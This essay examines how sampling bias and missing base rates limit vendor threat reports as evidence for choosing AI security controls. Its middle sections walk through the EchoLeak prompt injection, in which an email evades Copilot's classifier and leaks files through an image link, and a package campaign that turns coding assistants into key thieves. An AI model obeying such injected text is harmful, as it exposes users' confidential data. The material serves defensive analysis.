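# Vendor Threat Reports as Evidence for AI Security Controls: Sampling Bias and Base Rates

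## What threat reports contain and what a control designer needs from them

A threat report is a publication by a security vendor, an AI company or a researcher that describes observed attacks or gives statistics about them. Many reports from 2025 and 2026 cover AI, either as a tool attackers use or as their target. Organisations use these reports to choose AI security controls, which are safeguards that protect an AI system from attack or stop attackers from misusing one, such as access limits, input filtering, monitoring and account bans. Hardly any of the reports rest on a random sample. A case is included because a victim called for help, a product raised an alarm, an AI company closed an account or a researcher went looking, so the reported cases can differ systematically from the attacks that happen. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, and how much it matters depends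 on the decision being made.

Suppose a company is about to deploy an AI agent, a language model with software tools and permission to act, to read customers' emails, look up their accounts and issue refunds. The main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read and the agent carries them out. The company can afford one major security project before launch. It could buy an input filter, a classifier that screens incoming text for hidden instructions. It could tighten permissions so that a hijacked agent can reach few records and can't move money on its own. Or it could expand monitoring by logging every action and paying staff to respond to alarms. The security team has a folder of threat reports to help it choose.

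The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, recommends all three. It says input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks and calls least privilege critical (the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires). It gives no attack rates, so a company cannot use it to work out how much of each to buy. It also warns that threat intelligence on agents is still evolving, and that industry reports concentrate on the misuse of AI platforms rather than on threats unique to agents, so much of the folder may well cover the wrong subject.

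### Five kinds of report

Incident-response casework begins when a victim notices something and hires investigators. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm, draws on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations in 2025. Casework shows in detail how an intruder moved, but it leaves out victims who noticed nothing or handled the matter themselves. It also reveals little about attackers' use of AI, which often leaves no trace on the victim's machines. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), from a British security vendor, describes an intruder who ran about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products. Sophos could document this because the intruder had left the development framework on a device its analysts could examine. The company concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can show directly. This is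 plausible, but it doesn't indicate how much more common they are.

Telemetry is the data that a vendor's products send back automatically from customers' systems. In one two-week period, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion recorded events to 81,573 high and critical alerts. Telemetry doesn't depend on customers calling for help, which removes one source of sampling bias, but it covers only one vendor's customers and the activity its detectors recognise. An alert also doesn't establish that an attack occurred.

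An AI company's misuse report starts from accounts the company found using its models for harm. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. They chose accounts with enough detail to code, which limits what the totals mean. They coded the accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK separates tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage of an intrusion, from techniques, the means of achieving them. Each technique has a number, such as T1566 for phishing and T1587.001 for developing malware. Version 18, which Anthropic used, has 14 tactics. These codes let analysts compare incidents that different organisations describe in different words. They also limit what analysts can count, and Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has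 no number yet for an AI that runs a whole chain of attack stages by itself.

In a commissioned survey, a company pays to have security managers questioned. Saviynt, an identity-security vendor, published one with Cybersecurity Insiders in 2026, and Sophos cites its finding that 75% of respondents had discovered unapproved AI tools in use. Such surveys record what people remember and believe, so the data include their errors.

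Researchers also produce evidence without any victim, through demonstrations, scans and decoy systems. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a demonstration in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal files. A scan counts systems that attackers could reach, such as the more than 30,000 exposed installations of the agent software OpenClaw that Sophos mentions. A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine put online to record attacks against it. Scans measure exposure and decoys measure attempts, so neither counts harmed organisations.

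One publication often mixes several of these sources. Sophos combines its casework and telemetry with forum monitoring and other companies' surveys within about twenty pages, so the reader has to check separately how each number was produced. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds two more sources, tests of models' hacking ability and the monitoring of criminal forums. It also points out that companies own the logs of model use and most forensic evidence, and share them when it suits them.

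### Two families of control

A control can protect an AI system or defend against attackers who use AI. NIST, the US standards agency, gives each purpose its own focus area in the draft Cyber AI Profile it released in December 2025, and a third area covers using AI for defence. Sophos also distinguishes malicious targeting of AI from malicious use of AI.

Input filters, narrow permissions and logs of an agent's actions protect AI systems. An AI company can respond to attackers who use AI by banning their accounts or blocking their requests, while an ordinary company has to rely on measures such as faster patching, stronger login checks and calling back on a known number before acting on a voice request.

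Evidence about one family rarely applies to the other. Anthropic's 832 accounts belonged to people who used Claude to attack somebody, so data on those accounts contain almost no information about how often anyone attacks an agent built on Claude, which is what the refund company wants to know. A team that buys a prompt-injection filter because it read that "AI attacks are rising" has probably confused the two families.

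Some cases belong to both families. In the SANDWORM_MODE campaign, which Sophos describes, attackers published at least 19 software packages with names that imitated developer utilities and AI coding tools. The packages used prompt injection to make legitimate coding assistants fetch passwords and keys and send them out, so the assistants were first attacked and then used to steal. An analyst who adds up the two families must assign such a case to one of them or count it twice.

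### Populations, denominators and base rates

The population is the full set of things a number is meant to describe. For the refund company, it might be every firm that runs an email-reading agent this year. The figures in Mandiant (2026) describe a narrower population of targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025.

A rate is a count of cases divided by a total, the denominator, which is easily lost when the rate is repeated. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives voice phishing (fraud by telephone call) as the way in for 11% of the Mandiant investigations "where a vector could be identified". Sophos repeats the 11% without that condition. If Mandiant had run 1,000 investigations and found the entry point in 600 (both numbers are invented), the 11% would mean 66 cases, or 6.6% of all investigations, and the other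 400 could change the ranking of entry points.

Sophos' own telemetry raises a similar doubt. The company counted 81,573 alerts in a two-week window and puts the average at fewer than 50 per organisation. Its report gives a customer base of over 625,000, which would mean about one alert for every eight customers. An average close to 50 would mean a little over 1,600 organisations, so the window probably covered far fewer customers than the full base.

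A base rate is how often an attack occurs in a defined population over a defined period, whether or not anyone reports it. With A attacks among N organisations over T years,

r = A / (N × T).

If 400 companies running email agents suffer 12 successful injections in two years, r = 12 / (400 × 2) = 0.015 per company per year, or about one every 67 company-years. Published reports contain only part of A and seldom include N.

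A control designer also needs to know what a report counts as a case. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) pools data from almost a hundred contributors and covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. An incident is an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data demonstrably reached someone unauthorised. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is usually an incident but not a breach. Counting breaches instead of incidents can reverse a ranking. Finance had more incidents than healthcare (3,809 to 1,492) but fewer breaches (1,300 to 1,438).

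The methodology appendix of the full edition of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) describes the report's data as a "sample of convenience", meaning data collected because they were at hand. The data are more likely to include publicly disclosed breaches and less likely to include classified ones, and they may overrepresent ransomware because ransomware samples are so plentiful. Verizon quotes a margin of 0.9 percentage points for breaches as a whole, but that covers only chance variation. More cases from the same contributors would shrink the margin and leave the bias unchanged.

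The DBIR's best-known figure of the year is that ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data for payment, was present in 48% of breaches. In another appendix, Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist, explains that this does not mean an organisation has a 48% chance of being hit. The figure describes only organisations that suffered a breach, detected it and ended up in the data. If 2% of organisations suffer a breach in a year and the 48% share holds for all of them, about 1% of organisations suffer a breach with ransomware. If 20% suffer a breach, 9.6% suffer one with ransomware. The DBIR's figure is equally consistent with both breach rates, but a company would budget very differently for each.

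### Four claims and the data each one needs

Control designers mostly take four kinds of claims from threat reports: that an attack is possible, that it is common, that it is growing, or that a particular control stops it. EchoLeak is a good example for examining these claims because it is documented in unusual detail.

One case is enough to show that an attack is possible, provided that it is described in enough detail for others to check and the system resembles one's own. Researchers at Aim Security built a working version of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. As Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it, the attack doesn't require anyone to click on anything. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email whose instructions seem to address the human recipient, which gets it past Microsoft's injection classifier. When an employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot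 retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and writes confidential data into the web address of an image. Copilot's filter for outgoing links misses the address because it uses an alternative notation. The employee's software then automatically fetches the image through a Microsoft Teams service on the list of permitted sites, and the request delivers the data to the attacker. This proves that the attack was possible against Copilot as it stood in early 2025, and anyone who builds a similar assistant has good reason to look for the same flaw.

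Estimating the attack's base rate requires a count of attacks, the number of organisations exposed and some estimate of how many attacks the count missed. EchoLeak adds nothing to the count, because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real target, and told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. Reddy and Gujral put the number of businesses using Copilot at over 10,000 by mid-2024, which gives a rough denominator, but the number of known attacks is zero. Their paper's title includes the words "real-world", and the product and the flaw were real, but the only known attackers were researchers.

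Measuring growth requires two counts from the same population, made with the same definitions and the same ability to detect attacks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats a figure from the security vendor CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. CSIS cautions that most of these attacks used existing methods. A more basic problem is that the count could rise by 89% with no change in attackers' behaviour. If a vendor's customer base grew by 35% and its analysts recognised AI involvement 1.4 times as often as before, the count would rise by 89%, since 1.35 × 1.4 = 1.89. Nothing suggests that this happened at CrowdStrike, but the percentage alone cannot rule it out. EchoLeak is a single event, so it cannot show a trend, and its date reflects when Aim's researchers looked.

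The claim that a control stops an attack needs a comparison. If a share s₀ of attempts succeeds without the control and s₁ with it, the control's effectiveness is

E = 1 − s₁ / s₀.

If 40 of 1,000 injected emails succeed without a filter and 10 of 1,000 succeed with it, E is 0.75. The two sets of attempts have to be comparable, and the attackers have to be free to adapt, as Aim's researchers did when they worded their email to get past the classifier. Verizon says its data can show correlation at best, and that proving cause requires randomised trials. In Martin-Vegue's worked example, an imagined hospital adds login checks, continuous training and monthly phishing tests, and clicks on simulated phishing fall from 28% to 8% in six months. This drop doesn't show how well any one control stops real attacks, because several things changed at once, there was no comparable hospital that made no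 changes, and the clicks were counted in a drill.

EchoLeak shows that an input filter can fail, but not how often. A filter that lets through one injection in a thousand could have produced this case, as could one that lets through nine hundred in a thousand, and there is no tally of what the classifier had stopped. Readers also disagree about which control failed. Sophos cites EchoLeak as an example of weak input sanitisation, which points towards better filtering. Reddy and Gujral count the missed email too, but they also find a breach of least privilege, since Copilot drew an outsider's text into the same context as internal files. A vendor of filters and a vendor of access controls could therefore both honestly cite EchoLeak in support of their products.

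The refund company's three options therefore depend on the folder to different degrees. To justify the filter, the company needs to know how often adaptive attackers succeed with and without it, and how many honest emails it would block. Monitoring is worth more when there is more to find, so the base rate decides whether it justifies its cost. The case for tighter permissions depends least on such numbers, because an agent without the authority to pay refunds cannot pay one on an attacker's instructions, however often attackers try. Staff would have to approve refunds by hand, but the company can measure the time that takes itself.

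## How attacks are filtered before they reach a report

An attack is counted in a threat report only if it hits someone the vendor can see, someone detects it, an analyst investigates and classifies it, and the vendor publishes the result. Most attacks miss at least one of these steps, so reports undercount them. If every type of attack were missed at the same rate, a report would still show the right proportions. But some types are far more likely than others to be published, so the proportions in a report can differ greatly from those in the world.

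### From attack to published case

Vendors mostly see attacks on their own customers, who may be unusual. Akamai, for instance, sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. As Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Age of DDoScovery*, customers of its Prolexic service must own a block of internet addresses that Akamai can reroute through its own network, which rules out most small firms. For the DBIR, Verizon combines cases from its own investigators with cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and industry sharing groups, but an insurer mostly learns of breaches at firms that hold a policy and make a claim.

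Detection rates vary with the type of attack. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* studies a blocklist of malicious web domains that a large threat-sharing community compiled during the pandemic. Existing detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all the domains on the list when the community added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A report based only on those systems would therefore have understated the COVID-19 share of the list by more than half.

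Next, someone has to establish what happened. The 2026 DBIR contains 525 incidents of lost or stolen devices and documents, and victims confirmed a data breach in only 88 of them (17%), down from 82% a year earlier. Verizon suggests the drop may be partly because victims couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the data. A company that keeps no log of its AI agent's actions would have the same difficulty with a suspected prompt injection.

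The analyst then assigns the case to a category, if the evidence allows. When a detail is unknown, Verizon leaves the case out of the percentages for that detail, so its ranking of the types of equipment attacked covers only 9,723 of more than 22,000 breaches. Its second-largest category of attack method is "Other", which holds hacking and malware cases that nobody could classify more precisely. When one method leaves less evidence than the others, its share shrinks at this stage even if investigators examined every case.

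Publication removes more cases. Most vendors of commercial threat intelligence release only a small fraction of their reports to the public, as Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) note in *A different cup of TI?*, and they choose that fraction for marketing. Mandatory reporting also misses cases. Since May 2025, Australia has required companies with a turnover of at least AUD 3 million to report ransomware payments within 72 hours, but not attacks where they don't pay. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay. If Australian victims behave similarly, payment reports would miss about two thirds of attacks on these companies even if all of them complied.

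Breach statistics also exclude attacks that fail. If most companies install a good defence against one type of attack, that type will appear less often in the DBIR even if attackers try it as often as before.

The reporting probability, written r, is the chance that an attack of a given type ends up in a published report. (The letter stood for the base rate in an earlier formula; from here on it means the reporting probability.) It is the product of the chances at each stage, where each chance applies to the cases that survived the stage before:

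r = P(visible) × P(detected) × P(investigated) × P(classified) × P(published).

Suppose that type A is data theft with a stolen password, which looks much like an ordinary login, and type B is an attack with malicious software, which leaves files behind. With invented numbers, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the vendor | 80% | 80% |
| Detected | 10% | 50% |
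| Investigated | 50% | 100% |
| Classified | 50% | 100% |
| Published | 50% | 50% |
| Reporting probability r | 1% | 20% |

The vendor sees both types equally well and publishes them equally often. The factor of 20 between them is the product of three smaller differences, a fivefold one in detection and two twofold ones at later stages.

### How the filter changes the shares

Let Nᵢ be the true number of attacks of type i and rᵢ its reporting probability. A report will contain about Nᵢrᵢ cases of that type, so

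reported share of type i = Nᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼrⱼ,

where the sum runs over all types. If there are 900 attacks of type A and 100 of type B, the report will contain about 900 × 0.01 = 9 cases of A and 100 × 0.20 = 20 cases of B. Type B makes up 10% of the attacks and 20/29, or 69%, of the reported cases.

The same relation is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of B cases divided by the number of A cases:

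reported odds = true odds × k, where k = r_B / r_A.

Here the true odds are 100/900 = 0.11 and k is 20, so the reported odds are 2.22. To recover the true share, a reader divides the reported odds by k and converts the result with odds / (1 + odds). This requires only the ratio of the two reporting probabilities, which helps because an analyst may have a fair idea that malware is several times easier to catch than a stolen password without knowing what fraction of either gets caught.

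If k in the example is between 5 and 40, the true odds are between 2.22/5 = 0.44 and 2.22/40 = 0.056, so type B makes up between 31% and 5% of attacks. That range is wide, but B is a minority of attacks throughout it, despite filling more than two thirds of the report. For B to be the majority, k would have to be below 2.22.

The DBIR found ransomware in 48% of breaches. Ransomware is hard to overlook because the attacker has to contact the victim to get paid, while a quiet theft of data may never be discovered. If we assume that a breach with ransomware is between one and four times as likely to enter the data as a breach without it, dividing the reported odds of 0.92 by that factor puts ransomware's true share between 19% and 48%. Ransomware is a large threat anywhere in that range.

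For a new type of attack, the range for k may be too wide to help. Suppose the refund company's folder described 95 thefts with stolen passwords and 5 prompt injections, and the team thought the chance of an injection being reported was somewhere between one twentieth of the chance for a password theft and equal to it. The true share of injections could then be anything from 5% to 51%. Narrowing that range takes a second source of data with a different filter.

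The formula also assumes that every reported case happened, which isn't always true. Some reports count the victims that ransomware gangs list publicly. Verizon compared such lists with payments into the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets and found that, for the median gang, about 9% of listed victims had paid, compared with 31% of victims in its other data. Verizon concludes that a significant share of the listings may be invented or may be old breaches that gangs repost to look busier. It also points out that victims who pay quickly may never be listed, which would lower the percentage even without invented listings and would leave real attacks out of the count.

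### Larger samples and false trends

Collecting more cases doesn't correct any of this. With a reported share s and n cases, the usual 95% margin for chance variation is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

For the 29 cases in the example, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. If the vendor watched a hundred times as many attacks through the same filter, it would have 2,900 cases and a margin of 1.7 points. It would then estimate type B's share at between 67% and 71%. The true figure would still be 10%, but the narrower interval would give readers less reason to doubt the estimate.

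Better detection can raise the number of reported cases even when attackers change nothing, as in the CrowdStrike example. It can also change each attack type's share of those cases. Suppose the vendor starts detecting every type B attack instead of half of them, while the attacks themselves stay the same. The next report will contain 40 cases of B and 9 of A. The share of B rises from 69% to 82%, and the total number of cases rises by 69%. Either figure could appear in a headline about a surge in attacks. Lower detection rates can also hide a real increase. If attackers double their use of B and halve its chance of detection, the report will show the same 20 cases of B as last year.

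Bouwman and colleagues found a milder version of this in the output of two threat-intelligence vendors. They traced two jumps in the volume of technical data to one vendor introducing new types of report, which released a backlog of material at once.

A biased source can still measure a trend correctly if its bias stays constant. Dividing one year's odds by the previous year's gives

change in reported odds = change in true odds × change in k.

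If k is 20 in both years, it cancels, and the reported odds change by the same factor as the true odds. A claim about growth therefore depends more on the filter staying the same from year to year than on it being unbiased.

### How the 2026 DBIR handles the problem

The DBIR is a good case to study because Verizon documents its filter in more detail than most publishers do. Contributors' records are coded in VERIS, a common vocabulary for describing incidents. Each record must have values for at least seven details across 34 fields, such as the kind of attacker or the kind of damage, and include at least one broad method of attack. Verizon waives the seven-detail rule for denial-of-service attacks and can waive it for confirmed breaches. A poorly documented breach can therefore enter the data when a similarly documented incident of another kind would not, which raises the share of incidents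 that count as breaches. Verizon excludes attacks on private individuals unless they also harmed an organisation.

Verizon's methodology appendix lists three sources of error. The first is chance, with a margin of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, as mentioned earlier, and 0.7 points for incidents. Its charts show this uncertainty with slanted bar ends and with bundles of threads in place of single lines, which stops readers from making too much of small differences. Verizon doesn't treat the rise in breaches involving a human element from 60% to 62% as meaningful. But if a bar for ransomware also allowed for the range of k assumed above, it would span 29 points.

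The second source is biased sampling, which Verizon acknowledges without estimating its size. It combines data from many contributors in the hope that their biases "iron themselves out". Pooling helps when the contributors' biases differ. If a second contributor in the example reports 3% of both types, it adds 27 cases of A and 3 of B (assuming no duplicates), and the pooled share of B falls from 69% to 39%, which is still almost four times the true share. Pooling cannot add breaches that nobody notices, because they are missing from every contributor's files.

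Verizon calls the third source confirmation bias. The company searches its entire dataset for patterns, so it has no unused data left to test them on.

Changes in the sample from year to year make trends harder to read. Contributors come and go, and for the 2026 edition Verizon expanded its bulk collection of cases from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs. This could plausibly have raised k, the reporting probability of ransomware relative to other breaches. The reported share of ransomware rose from 44% to 48%, which multiplies the odds by 1.17, so a 17% increase in k would produce the whole rise with no change in the true share. The share of breaches that involved a supplier or other third party rose from 30% to 48%, and k for those breaches would have had to more than double to produce that rise. A real increase is the more likely explanation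 there, but several of the year's large public campaigns spread through suppliers, so the new collection methods probably contributed.

Categories also change between editions. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the exploitation of software vulnerabilities has become the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches, while credential abuse, the previous leader, is down to 13%. Credential abuse had stood at 22% a year earlier. The full edition explains that Verizon has added a new entry point, "pretexting", in which the attacker invents a story and talks the victim into helping, often by telephone. If a caller persuades a help desk to reset a password and then logs in with it, the breach can count as pretexting or as credential abuse, and Verizon records the earliest action it can determine. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been at 16%,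 so the category accounts for three of the nine points. The other six may reflect attackers' behaviour, the new mix of cases, or both.

Verizon also found that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. This figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to require a second proof of identity at login, because that control can also stop an intruder at later stages. A reader who saw only the fall from 22% to 13% might cut the control's budget.

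Another recoding had an even larger effect. The 2025 edition put network equipment such as routers and firewalls at 0.3% of breaches. Verizon has since moved remote access devices from the "server" category to the "network" category. Under the new rule, last year's figure becomes 1.5%, and this year's is 5%. Comparing the charts in the two editions would therefore show a nearly 17-fold rise, of which the recoding explains a factor of five.

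Recalculating the earlier year, as Verizon did here, is the right response when a category changes, and it also works when the contributors change. For its figures on ransom payments, Verizon added several firms that negotiate or trace such payments, which tripled or quadrupled the number of cases. It then recomputed the medians for 2023 and 2024 with the added cases. The downward trend persisted, and the median payment fell from $150,000 in 2024 to $139,875 in 2025. The extra cases are useful here because they came from firms with a different view of the market.

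Comparisons between industries cannot be corrected this way. According to the executive summary, differences in legal reporting duties and outside scrutiny can affect how an industry appears in the data. By the counts given earlier, 96% of the recorded incidents in healthcare were breaches, compared with 34% in finance. That gap may partly reflect differences in the attacks and partly differences in what each industry has to disclose.

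### What happens when vendors are compared

The size of a filter's effect is hard to judge from a single dataset. Comparing two vendors that claim to watch the same attackers gives some idea of how much each one misses.

Bouwman and colleagues made such a comparison for commercial threat intelligence. Vendors in this market sell reports on attackers and lists of indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses, web domains and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Subscriptions to the leading services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and the licences forbid customers to share the data. One of the researchers was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders, and so could analyse the data on its premises and pass on only aggregate results. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. Each vendor invents its own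 names for groups of attackers, so the team matched the names using a public list and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track.

For these groups, the two vendors' indicators hardly overlapped. On average they shared 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file fingerprints. The highest overlap was 21%, for one group's addresses. Indicators were counted as valid for 360 days, a generous rule that should overstate the overlap. In a separate comparison of all the indicators the vendors attached to their reports in late 2018, the second vendor's list contained 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first vendor's list contained 1.3% of the second's. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average.

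These numbers don't translate directly into the probability that an attack is reported. Attackers can use a fresh address for every victim, so two vendors may observe the same campaign and record different traces of it. Some names may have been matched incorrectly, and the data are at least eight years old. But if the indicators were genuine, each vendor missed nearly everything the other had found on attackers both claimed to follow, so neither list can have been close to complete. Customers were in no position to notice these gaps. In interviews with 14 security professionals who used such services, hardly anyone reported measuring coverage, and people worried far more about false alarms than about missed threats.

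Vendors do better as a group, at least on prominent attacks. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024, looking for public warnings or accounts of each. Together, leading security vendors had published research covering 42 of them, or 77.8%. However, the study included only attacks with a confirmed effect on operations and at least one public signal linked to them on or before the day they happened. This excluded attacks that no public source had picked up by then, so 77.8% is probably too high for infrastructure attacks in general. The vendors had also written about 4 of the 12 comparison cases, which were mostly serious vulnerabilities with no publicly known attack, so a published warning is weak evidence that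 anyone has attacked.

Denial-of-service attacks allow a stronger test, because researchers can observe many of them without a vendor's help. Hiesgen and colleagues, who included staff of the protection companies Akamai and Netscout, compared 24 industry reports from 22 vendors with ten datasets covering 2019 to mid-2023. They studied direct-path attacks, in which the attacker sends traffic straight to the target, and reflection attacks. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends other servers small requests that appear to come from the target, and the servers send much larger replies to the target.

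Each research instrument detects essentially one of the two types of attack. A network telescope is a large block of unused internet addresses. When an attacker floods a target directly and forges random sender addresses, some of the target's replies go to addresses in the block. Reflection attacks forge only the target's own address, so a telescope receives nothing from them. The honeypots in the study pose as servers that can be used for reflection, and they record an attack only if the attacker picks them. In the terms used above, r is close to zero for one class of attack at each instrument, and no correction factor can recover a class that the instrument never records.

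Two telescopes and two honeypots together recorded about 28.5 million targets, counting each address once per day. Only 0.55% of these targets appeared at all four. The overlap is small in large part because telescopes and honeypots detect different kinds of attack, so a target could appear at all four only if it suffered both kinds on the same day. Comparing the two honeypots is fairer, since both detect reflection attacks. Each recorded nearly half of all targets, but more than 40% of the targets recorded by either one were missing from the other. A telescope's size also affects how many targets it records. The larger telescope monitored over 20 times as many addresses as the smaller one and recorded six times as many targets.

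The researchers then gave their list of targets to the two companies, which checked it against their confidential records. Netscout confirmed between 2% and 6% of the targets recorded by any single instrument, but 20% of those recorded by all four, which were probably the largest attacks. The four instruments had recorded 23% of the targets in the Netscout data used for the comparison. Those data made up about 28% of Netscout's alerts and excluded the less severe ones. Akamai's records contained under 0.25% of the researchers' targets, although the instruments had recorded a third of Akamai's. So a large attack was much more likely than a small one to appear in several records, and a vendor's typical case is probably bigger than the typical attack.

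Trends also differed between sources. Of the 24 industry reports, five described growth in direct-path attacks and none described a decline. For reflection attacks, two described growth and three described a decline. None of the 24 clearly explained how the vendor identified an attack or compared its attack counts with the growth of internet traffic or of its customer base. In the ten data sets, direct-path attacks increased over the whole period at four of the five vantage points and decreased slightly at Akamai. After smoothing, Akamai's series was negatively correlated (−0.45) with that of a European internet exchange, a hub where networks swap traffic. The researchers attributed Akamai's different trends to its unusual customers.

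Counts of reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021 at all five vantage points. In 2022 they kept falling at three and stayed roughly level at the other two. The agreement in the first two years is better evidence than any single series, because counts from five vantage points that miss such different attacks are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

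## What AI companies' misuse reports can and cannot measure

AI companies' logs record what users asked a model to do, which is evidence that security vendors lack. The companies publish some of this evidence in misuse reports. The 2026 study by Guru and colleagues is the best one to examine closely because it gives percentages for a year of Anthropic's cases, while other companies mostly describe individual operations.

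### From banned accounts to percentages

Anthropic found the study's 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat-intelligence team, and banned them between March 2025 and March 2026. It based each account's ATT&CK codes on its own summary of the account's activity.

This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, which is not a count of attacks. Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so Anthropic seems to have counted each technique about once per account. If so, someone who asked Claude for one malicious program would add as much to the malware total as someone who asked for fifty.

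Most account holders wanted Claude's help with preparation. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts (67.3%), hiding what a program does in 64.7%, and disabling security tools and other defences in 54.9%. Lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, appeared in only 54 accounts (6.5%).

Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours some activities over others. Malware development leaves code in the log, while a request for a persuasive email may leave little that marks it as part of an attack. If accounts that worked on malware were three times as likely as the rest to enter the dataset, their true share would be 41% rather than the reported 67% (odds of 0.69 rather than 560/272 = 2.06). The finding that 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run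 software, has a similar problem. Claude Code sessions can leave a long record of commands, and Guru and colleagues don't report what share of ordinary customers use the tool, so the 80% doesn't show that attackers favour it.

The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one attacker can have several accounts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers automatically register new accounts and cycle through them to get around usage limits. A group that did this with ten Claude accounts could count as ten actors.

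Readers can't turn the 832 accounts into a rate of misuse, because the text of the study gives neither the total number of accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse nor the number of people who use Claude. If the 832 were half of those bans, and Anthropic caught 90% of the accounts that misused Claude, about 1,850 accounts would have misused it. If the 832 were a tenth of the bans, and Anthropic caught half of the accounts that misused Claude, the number would be 16,640. Dividing either number by the number of Claude users would give a rate of misuse per Claude user, but a company planning its defences needs the rate of attacks per company, which Anthropic's logs can't provide.

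### A risk score that adds its parts

Anthropic gives every account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Anthropic then sorts accounts into low, medium, high and critical tiers. The text does not give the components' weights or the score cutoffs between tiers.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply:

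risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

If any factor is zero, the attack fails and the risk is zero. Anthropic's score adds instead:

score = threat profile + model contribution + impact.

Guru and colleagues chose to add the parts of a score rather than multiply them, so that a case would stay visible when one part was missing or unclear. Their examples include an actor who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim, and an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit while experimenting with a coding tool. Anthropic wants to notice both cases, but multiplication would give each a score of zero.

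Adding the parts makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve an investigator's time, but it weakens the link between the score and actual harm. Suppose each part can contribute up to 33 points (the weights are invented). The malware builder might get 30 points for threat profile, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact, for a total of 60. An actor who had done some damage and got 20 points for each part would also score 60. A high impact value may also reflect damage that never happened, because potential impact counts too. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". To estimate its losses, a company needs the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the cost if it does, none of which the score provides.

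Guru and colleagues checked whether the score merely reflects attackers' skill. Removing technical sophistication from the score left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Lateral movement was a much better marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But if Anthropic rates the model's contribution higher when the model does hands-on work inside a network, part of that gap comes from how the score is calculated. The paper describes no check for this like the one for sophistication.

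### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. This rise of 22.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 416 accounts in each half, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 7 points.

Anthropic also concludes that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. A rising share doesn't establish that, and the text doesn't report how many of the 832 accounts fall in each half. The possible splits lead to very different conclusions:

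| Accounts in first half | Accounts in second half | Medium or higher, first half | Medium or higher, second half | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 282 | 550 | 94 | 309 | +227% |
| 416 | 416 | 139 | 233 | +67% |
| 550 | 282 | 184 | 158 | −14% |

All three rows produce the published percentages. If more than about 521 of the accounts came from the first half, the number of riskier accounts fell while their share rose.

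Anthropic gave Verizon eleven months of data on 793 actors for the 2026 DBIR, then extended the data to twelve months for its own study. If it kept all 793 actors, the extra month added only 39, compared with an average of 72 a month before. This may be because Anthropic hadn't finished investigating the latest cases, but it doesn't support the claim of growth.

Guru and colleagues grant that better detection may have contributed to the higher share. As with other reports, a change in the filter can create a false trend. The odds of a medium or higher rating rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of 2.5. The filter would explain the whole rise only if riskier accounts' chance of entering the dataset, relative to that of low-risk accounts, had also risen by a factor of 2.5 since the first half. If that relative chance had risen by a factor of 1.5, the true odds would still have risen by a factor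 of 1.7.

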